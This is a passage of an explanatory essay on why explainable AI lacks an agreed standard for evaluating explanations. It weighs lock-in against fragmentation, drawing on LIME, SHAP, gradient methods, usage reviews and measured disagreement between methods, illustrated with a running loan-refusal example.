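# Lock-in or fragmentation: why explainable AI has no agreed standard for evaluating explanations

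## What do lock-in and fragmentation mean for explainable AI?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that make a model's behaviour understandable to people. These models are built by machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, which can run to hundreds of billions, until its outputs fit past data. No programmer writes down the resulting rule. Such a model can predict well even when its developers cannot tell why it gave one output rather than another. Some XAI researchers respond by building models simple enough to read, such as short lists of rules. Others leave the model unchanged and produce a *post-hoc explanation*, which is an explanation of a model that has already been trained.

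Suppose that a bank's model scores each loan application between 0 and 1, and that the bank lends at 0.5 or more. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and heavy debts scores 0.3. She wants to know why, and what she could do about it. The loan officer wants to know whether to overrule the model, and an auditor wants to know whether the refusal was lawful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe the duty of creditors in the United States to send a notice with the "principal reasons" for a refusal, and argue that those reasons must reflect the actual basis of the model's decision.

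XAI researchers have many ways to produce explanations but no agreed way to tell good ones from bad ones. One diagnosis is lock-in, meaning that the field settled too early on a few methods and cannot easily leave them. The rival diagnosis is fragmentation, meaning that the field produced too many incompatible methods and never agreed on what makes an explanation good.

### The boom and the early complaint

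*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues, and the idea behind it to John McCarthy's work in 1958. Interest took off much later, around 2015 judging by web searches and publications, according to Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. This was a few years after a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest.

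Two events in 2016 brought explainable AI funding and made it more urgent. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which many people read as including a "right to explanation" of automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, denied that the regulation creates a legally binding one. In the same year DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence. According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), DARPA wanted models that were more explainable but no less accurate. It also wanted users to understand individual decisions, predict how a system would behave and perhaps correct its mistakes.

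DARPA named three strategies: altering deep networks so that they learn features people can interpret ("deep explanation"), building readable models from the start, and inferring an approximate readable model from an opaque one ("model induction"). But *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the programme as largely concerned with post-hoc explanations of single decisions by deep networks. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, think that it brought post-hoc methods into the mainstream and left readable models as something of an afterthought. If they are right, the programme gave post-hoc methods the kind of early push that someone arguing for lock-in would look for.

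The programme did address evaluation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for DARPA's researchers, has a chapter on measuring performance with human participants. But the teams' findings did not point to a single standard. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) concluded from their work in the programme that explanations must be closely tailored to their scenario, and that people form wildly wrong ideas of how an AI system works and cling to them.

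Researchers complained about the lack of standards almost as soon as the XAI boom began. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) reported little consensus on what interpretability is or how to evaluate it. Nine years later, Afroogh and colleagues still find no agreement on whom XAI is for, what it should achieve or how to measure its success.

### How the main methods work

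*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes **LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may be simple near one input. For the refused applicant, LIME makes several thousand altered copies of her application, runs each through the bank's model and records the scores. It gives each copy a weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the real application and σ sets how far "nearby" extends. It then fits a linear model to the weighted results, using a limited number of features. The coefficients are the explanation, showing how much income, debt and any other selected features count towards the score. LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is g's error in imitating the bank's model f under the weights π, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.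 LIME uses only the model's outputs, so it works on any model. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

A list of scores of this kind, one per input feature, is a *feature attribution*. **SHAP** (SHapley Additive exPlanations) produces another, from a rule in game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the model's score is the payout. Suppose that only income and debt matter, and that the average applicant scores 0.7. Given only our applicant's income, the expected score is 0.6; given only her debts, 0.5; given both, 0.3. If income comes first, it accounts for a fall of 0.1 and debt for a fall of 0.3. If debt comes first, each accounts for 0.2. The Shapley value is the average over the orders: −0.15 for income and −0.25 for debt,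 which add up to the whole gap of −0.4. For M features the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, f(S) is the expected score given only the features in S, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before feature i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP partly because they found it often unclear "when one method is preferable over another". They showed that LIME and five other methods all explain an output as a sum of feature effects. They then proved that only one attribution of this form has three properties. The effects add up to the output (local accuracy). A missing feature gets zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which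 other features are present, its score does not fall (consistency). This is a strong result, but it holds only once someone has decided what it means for a feature to be missing. SHAP averages over the values the feature might have taken. To keep the computation manageable, several of its estimators assume that features vary independently, but some features, such as income and debt, do not.

**Gradient methods** use the model's internals. A gradient is the rate at which the model's score changes as an input changes. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient for every pixel of an image and displayed its size as brightness, producing a *saliency map*. The justification is that, close to any one image, the network behaves approximately like a linear model with the gradients as its weights. The method is fast because it needs only one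 backward pass through the network, but the maps tend to be noisy. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents a popular variant, Grad-CAM, which takes gradients at a late layer instead and produces a coarser heatmap.

Plain gradients fail where the model is flat. Say that the bank's model treats all debts above £20,000 alike, and that the applicant owes £40,000. A small change in her debt changes nothing, so debt gets a score of zero even though it sank her application. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, identified this fault and proposed *integrated gradients*. The user picks a *baseline input*, a set of reference values that stands for the absence of the features (a black image, for instance), and the program accumulates gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

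IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The attributions then add up to the difference between the two outputs, F(x) − F(x′).

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both come with uniqueness proofs, yet they can disagree even on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that equals the lower of two numbers. This could be a loan score that equals the lower of an income rating and a savings rating, with a baseline of 0 for both. For an applicant with 1 for income and 3 for savings, integrated gradients assign the whole score to income, while Shapley values split it equally because neither rating raises the score when the other is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", and I doubt anyone could choose less subjectively without first saying what the explanation is for.

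**Counterfactual explanations** state which variables would have needed which other values, with everything else constant, for the model to return a different result. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. Ideally the change is the smallest that works, but which change is smallest depends on the distance measure used to compare, say, a pay rise with a paid-off debt, and there are usually several valid answers. Wachter and colleagues often prefer to offer a range of them, since some variables are easier to change than others. They aimed to help the person understand the decision, contest it and get a better result next time, none of which requires explaining the model's internal logic.

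### Faithful, plausible, useful

People judge explanations by several criteria. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating *faithfulness*, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from *plausibility*, how convincing or sensible it looks to people. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, add *usefulness*, how much an explanation affects someone's performance at a task, and *consistency*, how stable the explanation is when the input changes slightly.

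An explanation of the loan refusal can have any one of these three qualities and lack the other two. Suppose first that the model refused the applicant because of her postcode, but the bank tells her that her income was too low. She finds this explanation plausible, but it lacks the other two qualities. She gets a better-paid job and applies again, and the model refuses her again.

Now suppose the model combines 400 variables and the bank sends her the exact contribution of each, including several that run against common sense. The document is faithful, but she does not believe it and could not use it even if she did. Ribeiro and colleagues argued in 2016 that no one can be expected to follow hundreds of weights, however accurate.

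The strangest case is an explanation that is only useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text model with a display that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. In the bank, a loan officer who has to catch mistaken refusals would see random financial entries highlighted beside the sound refusals and, say, the form's serial number beside the mistaken ones. The officer would soon learn to distrust refusals with silly reasons and would catch more mistakes. Yet the highlighted entries have no connection with how the model reached its score, and on the mistaken refusals, where the display helps, they do not even look sensible.

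Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement nor users' task performance. That seems right, but it leaves open how much faithfulness should count relative to the other criteria. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users found technically correct explanations unintelligible and asked for concrete examples from their own care setting. It accepts that plausibility in context may sometimes serve people better than exhaustive detail. An expert in the same study warned that in critical medical uses a false explanation could be the deadlier failing.

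Inconsistent vocabulary makes this harder to follow. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers refer to faithfulness, or something close to it, as fidelity, descriptive accuracy, accountability and transparency, among other names. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, matches plausibility with what other researchers call coherence, localization or comprehensibility. A reader who compares two papers on "transparency" may therefore be comparing different criteria.

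### What each diagnosis predicts

The idea of lock-in comes from economics. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. It showed that chance events can commit an economy to a technology that is hard to dislodge and not necessarily the most efficient. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived. Drivers may begin on either side of the road, but once one side gets far enough ahead, everybody joins it, whether or not it is the better side.

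In the model behind this, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. To someone who prefers B, A is worth a + s·n_A and B is worth b + s·n_B, where b is larger than a, n_A and n_B count earlier adopters, and s is the value each earlier adopter adds. That person still chooses A once n_A − n_B exceeds (b − a)/s. For example, if b − a is 10 points and each earlier adopter adds 1 point, a lead of 11 adopters for A is enough. From then on every newcomer chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. The winner depends on the chance order of arrival, and a small subsidy for B will not reverse the outcome.

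Explanation methods plausibly work the same way. A method with many users acquires well-tested software, tutorials, and colleagues and reviewers who already know how to read its output. Lock-in in XAI would then mean that an early choice persists because switching is costly, even when better options exist. An article on path dependence at FindLaw, a legal reference site, uses the term more strictly, only for cases where a superior alternative exists, people know of it and switching would not cost much. Under either definition, anyone who alleges lock-in has to show that some neglected method is better, which is very hard if the field has no shared criterion of "better".

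Thomas Kuhn's account of immature sciences is a natural comparison for fragmentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Thomas Kuhn* explains that a mature science has a paradigm, here meaning an exemplary solution that researchers use, among other things, as the standard for judging new solutions. Before a field has one, competing schools differ over procedures, theories and even metaphysics, and spend much of their energy arguing about these fundamentals. Individual schools can still make progress, but the field as a whole has little to build on. Kuhn's example was optics before Newton, when each school gave most weight to the phenomena that its own theory explained best.

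The founding papers of XAI show a similar pattern. Simonyan and colleagues tested their saliency maps on locating objects in images and had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 contest. Ribeiro and colleagues tested, among other things, whether non-experts using LIME could pick the classifier that would do better in the real world. Lundberg and Lee relied on their three properties and on agreement with human intuition. Sundararajan and colleagues chose axioms because every empirical test they could think of could not separate faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or in the altered data. These criteria are all sensible, but together they do not provide a ranking of the methods.

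The analogy with Kuhn is limited because his schools of optics were all trying to explain the same light, whereas an applicant, a loan officer and an auditor may need different things from an explanation. A variety of methods could simply reflect those different needs. Variety becomes fragmentation when methods and tests multiply without shared criteria, so that nobody can compare the results or build on them. Here a *test*, which many papers call a metric, is a procedure that scores an explanation against a criterion.

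| Level | Lock-in predicts | Fragmentation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Methods practitioners use | A few early methods dominate, and go on dominating after people know of better ones | Teams choose differently, or choose by convenience, with no shared grounds for the choice |
| Methods researchers study | Most work extends the early methods, and rivals get little attention | New methods keep appearing, and none clearly outranks the rest |
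| Tests both apply | The same few tests appear everywhere, flaws included | Papers select or invent their own tests, and the results conflict |

Evidence of lock-in has to show that people stay with a method that is worse for their purpose because switching would take too much effort or money. A count of which methods practitioners use is not enough, because one method can dominate without shutting out a better one. Where no agreed test ranks the methods, a data scientist has little reason to look beyond the one with the best software, and many such choices will produce a concentrated market.

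The tests may be more revealing than the methods. Arthur's reasoning applies to them at least as strongly, since each paper that reports a test makes another comparison possible and so makes the test more valuable. We would therefore expect the field to have converged on some test by now, even a poor one. If it has not, either increasing returns were too weak for tests, or something else kept researchers from agreeing on one.

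Both diagnoses can also be right, at different levels. Molnar and colleagues judged in 2020 that the field was approaching "a state of readiness and stability", with many methods available in open-source software. In the same paper, they noted that the field had no accepted definition of interpretability and no ground-truth explanations to check those methods against.

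## Did practice settle too early on a few methods?

The first evidence for lock-in is how often the same methods appear. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LIME and SHAP together have more than 100,000 citations and are the most common XAI methods in practice. Citation counts exaggerate use, because critics cite the methods too. Reviews of applied research give a better measure, because they record which methods each study used.

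### How concentrated is use?

*eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Hettikankanamage, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reviews 44 journal articles that used XAI to explain predictions from numerical data, in fields from civil engineering to finance. The articles came from a search of two databases for the years 2017 to 2023, limited to journals in the top quarter of a ranking. SHAP appears in 35 of the articles and LIME in 10. The next most common method, the partial dependence plot (a curve of the model's average output as one feature varies), appears in 6. However, the selection favours SHAP because it left out studies of raw images or text and studies that offered only heatmaps, where Grad-CAM and other gradient methods would have competed with it.

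In cancer imaging, by contrast, no single method dominates. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) covers 371 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2024, found through PubMed and Scopus, that applied XAI to radiological images and described it in some detail. Of these, 305 (82.2%) relied on post-hoc explanations, 45 combined them with a readable model, and only 21 (5.7%) relied on a readable model alone. The most common method depends on the type of scan. Researchers used Grad-CAM in 19 of 46 mammography studies and SHAP in 3, but SHAP in 50 of 139 CT studies and Grad-CAM in 29. Visual methods such as Grad-CAM were the most common at first, but SHAP and its relatives have since become about as common, and in some years more common.

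The largest of these counts, *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024), covers 512 journal articles from January 2021 to February 2024, found by searching Web of Science for applications of XAI. SHAP and LIME were the most common methods for explaining single outputs. Some 79% of the articles used post-hoc explanations, 12% used models described as explainable in themselves, and 9% used both. The 12% figure is probably too low as a measure of how many people use such models. The review points out that decision trees and logistic regression appear in countless other papers without the label "XAI", and a search for that term misses them.

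Use is even more concentrated in some specialities. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* found 22 studies that used XAI methods, of which 21 used SHAP and one used LIME. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* calls SHAP the de facto standard in its field. *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* describes SHAP as by far the most widely adopted attribution technique in the medical literature, but warns against mistaking that popularity for causal validity. Use is therefore very concentrated for tabular data and much less so for images.

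### How a lead could sustain itself

In Arthur's model of lock-in, each adopter makes a technology more valuable to the next one. In XAI, this could most obviously happen through free software. According to Fotopoulos, post-hoc methods dominate cancer imaging largely because they are easy to implement and work with many kinds of model, and SHAP spread because it is easy to access. SHAP also fits the tools analysts already have. Its library includes a fast version for models made of decision trees, and 19 of the 35 SHAP articles that Hettikankanamage and colleagues found use SHAP to explain one such model, XGBoost.

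Software can also make methodological choices for users without their noticing. When SHAP treats an applicant's debts as missing, for example, the program can fill in debts drawn from all applicants, whatever their income. This gives *marginal* Shapley values. Drawing only from applicants with similar incomes gives *conditional* Shapley values and avoids pairing a student's income with a surgeon's mortgage. *shapr* (2025), which introduces a package built around conditional values, argues that they are more realistic and more relevant in practice, and reports that almost all other Shapley packages compute only marginal values.

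This looks like lock-in to a default, but the default isn't clearly worse. If the bank's model ignores postcodes, but postcodes track income, conditional values can still give the postcode a nonzero score, because knowing it changes the output one expects from the model. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses postcodes would be better off with marginal values.

Familiarity probably helps too. Rawal and colleagues' new method, Rule of Thumb, defines importance quite differently from SHAP, yet they advertise that users can view its scores in the same plots, presumably because they expect users to resist anything else. *CLE-SH* (Kim, Lee and Seo, 2024) reviewed recent papers that used SHAP and found that in many of them, researchers picked a few "important" features by looking at the plots, without testing for statistical significance. That suggests habit more than a considered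 choice of method.

Peer review and training could also favor methods already in use. A reviewer who has seen SHAP plots in a dozen accepted papers may ask for one in the next, and may want a long justification for an unfamiliar method. Students may learn the methods their supervisor's code already runs. The evidence for both is circumstantial, since the literature reviews counted methods and did not examine what journals or teachers had required.

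### The attack on LIME and SHAP

If users are locked in to a method, we would expect them to keep using it even after a serious fault becomes public. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exposed such a fault. Both methods rely on altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real case. A dishonest lender could therefore build a system that sends realistic applications to a discriminatory model and artificial-looking ones to a harmless model. Real applicants would get discriminatory decisions, but the explanations from LIME and SHAP would be based mostly on the harmless model and would not reveal the discrimination.

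Slack and colleagues tried this on records of criminal defendants, crime figures for American communities and 1,000 German loan applications. In each case the hidden model based its decisions on one sensitive feature alone, race in the first two and gender in the third. LIME ranked an innocuous feature first in every test case from the two crime datasets and in 91% of the loan cases. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. With one innocuous feature as a decoy, the attack pushed the sensitive feature out of first place in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. With two decoys, which they tried only on the crime data, it succeeded in about 70% of cases. The loan system that fooled SHAP also agreed with the hidden model on only 80% of applicants, whereas the one that fooled LIME agreed on all of them. Slack and colleagues concluded that such explanations are not enough to establish whether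 a classifier discriminates in sensitive applications.

Use of the methods did not fall after the attack. Of the 44 articles in the review by Hettikankanamage and colleagues, 35 used SHAP and only 5 appeared before 2021, so at least 30 of the SHAP articles came out after the attack. All 512 articles in *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* are later than the attack, and *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* records a marked rise in the use of XAI methods, especially SHAP, as late as 2025. Some researchers have also tried to repair the methods. *SHLIME* (2025) offers a defence against the attack, more than five years after the attack was published.

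These figures fit lock-in, but they are weaker evidence than they look. XAI research as a whole was growing fast, and nobody knows how fast SHAP would have spread without the attack. Most users also may not have had a reason to stop using these methods. The attack needs a developer who wants to deceive, and an engineer predicting the strength of a concrete beam has no motive to deceive herself. She has the milder problem that her explanation depends partly on how the model treats inputs that never occur. But a lender may want to deceive an auditor who examines its model, so the auditor would find it hard to defend continuing to rely on LIME or SHAP alone. The reviews do not separate these two kinds of use.

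### What practitioners report

Counts of published papers cannot show why people chose a method. For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers and practitioners about a recent project, including why they chose their method, and received 43 replies. The main results exclude nine respondents who had used only readable models, since questions about choosing and checking post-hoc methods hardly applied to them, and cover the other 34.

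Of these 34 respondents, 24 (70.6%) had used feature attribution. The next most common class was concept-based explanations (29.4%), which describe a model's behaviour in terms of higher-level ideas such as "striped". These results match the reviews, but the 24 mentions of feature attribution were spread over 16 techniques, and the respondents named 40 methods in all. If each of the 16 techniques was mentioned at least once, none of them, including SHAP, can have had more than nine mentions, a much smaller share than 35 articles out of 44.

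Respondents could give several reasons for their choice.

| Reason for choosing the method | Users of post-hoc methods (34) | Users of readable models only (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to implement, or well documented | 52.9% | 55.6% |
| Popular | 47.1% | 44.4% |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% | 66.7% |
| User-friendly interface for the end user | 23.5% | 33.3% |

Nearly half of the post-hoc users chose a method because it was popular, which is an example of increasing returns. Choosing a method because it is easy to implement is harder to classify. It may mean that the alternatives took too much work to adopt, or just that respondents saw no other reason to prefer one method to another.

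The difficulties they reported support the second reading. Of the respondents, 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, 26.5% were unsure how to set a method's parameters, and 23.5% did not know which method to choose. Only 11.8% complained that they could not find an easy off-the-shelf implementation. Many of these respondents seem to have had plenty of software but no way to tell which was better.

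They checked their explanations in equally varied ways. Most often, they compared them with expert knowledge (44.1%), ran sanity checks suited to the problem (38.2%) or used a quantitative measure (35.3%). Only 11.8% ran a user study, and 23.5% had not evaluated correctness, most of them because the explanations matched what they expected. Even so, about three-quarters thought the method had helped them significantly or moderately.

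The sample is too small to support firm conclusions, since each respondent accounts for about three percentage points. Even if the 34 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around the 29.4% who cited rigorous backing would run from about 17% to 46%. The sample was not random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to reply. Of the 34, 70.6% worked in academia and only six in industry, so we can learn little from the survey about banks or hospitals. Only 8.8% gave compliance with regulations as a goal, and that share would surely be higher among lenders.

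The bias towards academics probably also exaggerates variety, because people who study explanation methods try out more of them than an applied team with a deadline. The review of 44 articles, on the other hand, exaggerates concentration by leaving out images and text. Some of the 16 techniques may also be closely related. For example, Hettikankanamage and colleagues list Kernel SHAP, which is one way to estimate SHAP values, as a separate technique from SHAP. Both results can be roughly right if applied researchers with tabular data mostly use SHAP while people closer to machine-learning research use a wider range of methods. Feature attribution was the main subject of only about 18% of the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues also counted.

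### Was there a better method to switch to?

This widespread use amounts to lock-in only if people passed over a better method because switching was too much trouble, and the history of LIME and SHAP gives some reason to doubt that. SHAP appeared a year after LIME and overtook it. *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* suggests that SHAP's mathematical guarantees may explain this, and notes that critics had faulted LIME for giving different explanations of the same input on different runs. So users did leave an established method for one they thought better, although the switch was easy because both methods work on any model and return a score for each feature. This is evidence against lock-in to a particular method, but it does not rule out lock-in to feature attribution or to post-hoc explanation in general.

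Readable models are the most serious candidate for a neglected alternative. In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021), Rudin and colleagues complain that recent papers mistakenly folded the older field of interpretable machine learning into "XAI", and that review papers fail to distinguish explaining a black box from designing a model that needs no explanation. They add that "simple-yet-accurate models exist for so many real-world datasets".

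One family of such models is the *generalised additive model*. For the loan applicant, it would compute the score as a sum,

score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₁₂(income, debt),

where f₁ and f₂ are curves that the training procedure fits to past data and f₁₂ is a surface that captures how the two features interact. The loan officer can look up the applicant's income on the first curve and read off what it added to her score. The explanation is faithful by construction because the curves are the model.

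These models were once thought to be less accurate, but on tabular data the gap now looks small. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model with pairwise terms on 300 tabular datasets, and it ranked in the top third of more than 30 models. They then removed a region from the training data for 40 prediction problems and tested the models on that region. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading black-box model made of many decision trees. They also describe an earlier benchmark by Kruschel and colleagues, in which seven additive models were competitive with five black boxes on 20 datasets. This is the best evidence for the lock-in diagnosis, because SHAP is most dominant on tabular data. If a bank can get about the same accuracy from a model that needs no separate explanation, it may have little reason to train a black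 box and then run SHAP on it.

There are several possible answers, and most do not involve lock-in. Additive models may be less readable than they appear. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that popular versions learn surfaces too irregular for practitioners to interpret meaningfully or check against what they know of the subject. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on interactions among many features. For images and language, there is often no readable model to switch to. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, accept that many modern models have no known interpretable design and that post-hoc methods are then often the only tools available.

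The large comparison by Dimitriadis and colleagues dates only from November 2026. In January of that year, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still found little empirical guidance on how readable models compare, and tested 16 of them to fill the gap. A data scientist who chose XGBoost and SHAP in 2021 was generally not rejecting an option she knew to be better, so her choice would not count as lock-in under the strict definition, which requires that people know of the superior alternative. It is also unclear how far post-hoc methods displaced readable models, since 18 of the 43 survey respondents had used a readable model.

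A second candidate is a corrected version of SHAP. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews simple models for which SHAP scores mislead, for instance by giving some importance to features that are irrelevant to the output. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) proposed both a new definition of the scores that avoids the known flaws and a practical way to estimate them. If practitioners still ignore the correction in several years, lock-in will be a natural explanation, but so far the delay is no longer than expected for a new method.

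Rule of Thumb is a third candidate, and its cost advantage is easy to verify. By default, SHAP makes 500 extra calls to the model for each explanation and LIME makes 5,000, which is expensive when a company charges for every call. Rule of Thumb makes none, because it learns from outputs the model has already produced. Its advantage in quality is much harder to establish. Using a model that predicts the outcome of court appeals, Rawal and colleagues compared each method's highlights with the passages human annotators had marked as important. Rule of Thumb scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74 and LIME 0.62, where a perfect match scores 1 and random highlighting scored 0.47. This tests plausibility, since the annotators marked what they thought important and the model may have relied on something else. A data scientist who wants the most faithful explanation would learn very little from these scores about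 whether to switch.

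## How often do explanation methods contradict one another?

The choice between explanation methods would matter little if they usually gave the same answer. Shanklin and colleagues describe a loan refusal for which two reasonable methods give entirely different reasons. The bank's model predicts the probability p that the applicant will default. Her score is the log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), so a higher score is worse.

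Four things count against the applicant. A record of missed payments adds 3 to her score and a run of recent credit inquiries adds 2.5, whatever else is in her file. A short credit history and high utilisation (she is using most of her available credit) add a combined 4, but only when they occur together. Her score is therefore 9.5 higher than that of an approved applicant with none of these problems.

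Shapley values average each factor's contribution over the orders in which the factors could be added. If the short history comes first, it adds nothing and the high utilisation then adds 4. In the reverse order, the short history adds 4, so each factor gets an average of 2. The other method, *occlusion*, removes one factor at a time and records how far the score falls. Removing either factor lowers the score by 4, because the effect requires both, so each gets the full 4.

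| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in score if removed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the bank's notice has room for two reasons, Shapley values give missed payments and inquiries, while occlusion gives the short history and high utilisation. The two notices share no reasons, although both calculations are exact and describe the same model. The Shapley values add up to 9.5, while the occlusion effects add up to 13.5 because they count the joint effect twice.

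This could hurt the applicant if, for example, the utilisation figure is a clerical error. Correcting it would lower her score by 4, more than any other single correction except lengthening her credit history, but the Shapley notice gives her no reason to check it. Occlusion can also miss factors that matter. If either factor alone were enough to trigger a penalty of 8, removing just one would change nothing, so occlusion would give both factors zero, while Shapley values would give each 4. For this reason, Shanklin and colleagues do not propose occlusion as the replacement.

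American regulation does not settle the matter either. The official commentary forbids creditors to leave out a principal reason but does not require any one method of selecting the reasons. In 2022, researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to select them, and the bank later filed a patent application for the procedure.

### Measuring the disagreement

An invented example shows that methods can conflict, but not how often they do. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, who all used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

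Of the 25 interviewees, 21 said that explanations disagree when their top features differ, 19 when they show the same feature pushing the output in opposite directions, and 18 when they order the top features differently. Sixteen also looked at whether one feature, such as salary, outranked another, such as credit score. Almost nobody compared the raw numbers, because 24 thought that a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value were not directly comparable.

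Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is *feature agreement*, the share of the top k features that explanations A and B have in common:

FeatureAgreement(A, B, k) = |top(A, k) ∩ top(B, k)| / k.

In the credit example with k = 2, it is 0. Stricter versions count a shared feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign or both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

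They applied these measures to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a way of estimating SHAP values for any model), plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input. The data came from 4,937 criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset, 1,000 German loan applicants, a corpus of news articles and a collection of photographs. The eight predictive models ranged from logistic regression to deep networks. For the methods that rely on sampling, they used enough samples that adding more barely changed the explanations, so most of the disagreement they found is not sampling error.

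Agreement between methods ranged from almost complete to none. LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 on photographs divided into regions. Plain gradients and gradients times input shared 61% of their top 11 words on news sentences, one of the better results for text. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words in those sentences. On individual pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, about what two random rankings would give.

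Some of these figures are easier to interpret when compared with chance. With the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Random lists would average 0.71, so a fairly high score means very little. In the news data, 11 words are about a quarter of an average sentence, so random lists would share about 25%. The 61% is therefore real but partial agreement. Rank correlation can fall below zero even with seven features, and for a neural network trained on COMPAS it was negative for multiple defendants in 10 of the 15 pairs of methods.

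The methods tended to disagree more when there were more features, and at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. Results on photographs suggest that the size of the features matters too, but the team used regions to compare LIME with KernelSHAP and pixels to compare gradient methods, so the methods differed as well as the feature size.

Later measurements give similar results. In a study of credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that SHAP and LIME share eight of their ten most important features across the whole dataset. But the rank correlation among those eight is only 0.43, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with so few features. Home ownership ranks first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. Either method would do for a rough list of relevant features, but a creditor who had to name the main reason for a decision could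 not treat them as interchangeable.

Disagreement between methods can also change conclusions about the models. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three neural networks to recognise diseases in chest X-rays. They measured how much the highlighted area moved during the last stage of training, using 2,430 images that every network classified correctly both before and after that stage. A score of 1 means the area did not move.

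| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

A hospital that wanted the network with the most stable explanations would choose InceptionV3 if it used LayerCAM and DenseNet201 if it used Grad-CAM++, even though both methods are related to Grad-CAM. ResNet50V2 comes last under both methods, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the difference when they call it a complete reversal.

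### What people do when explanations conflict

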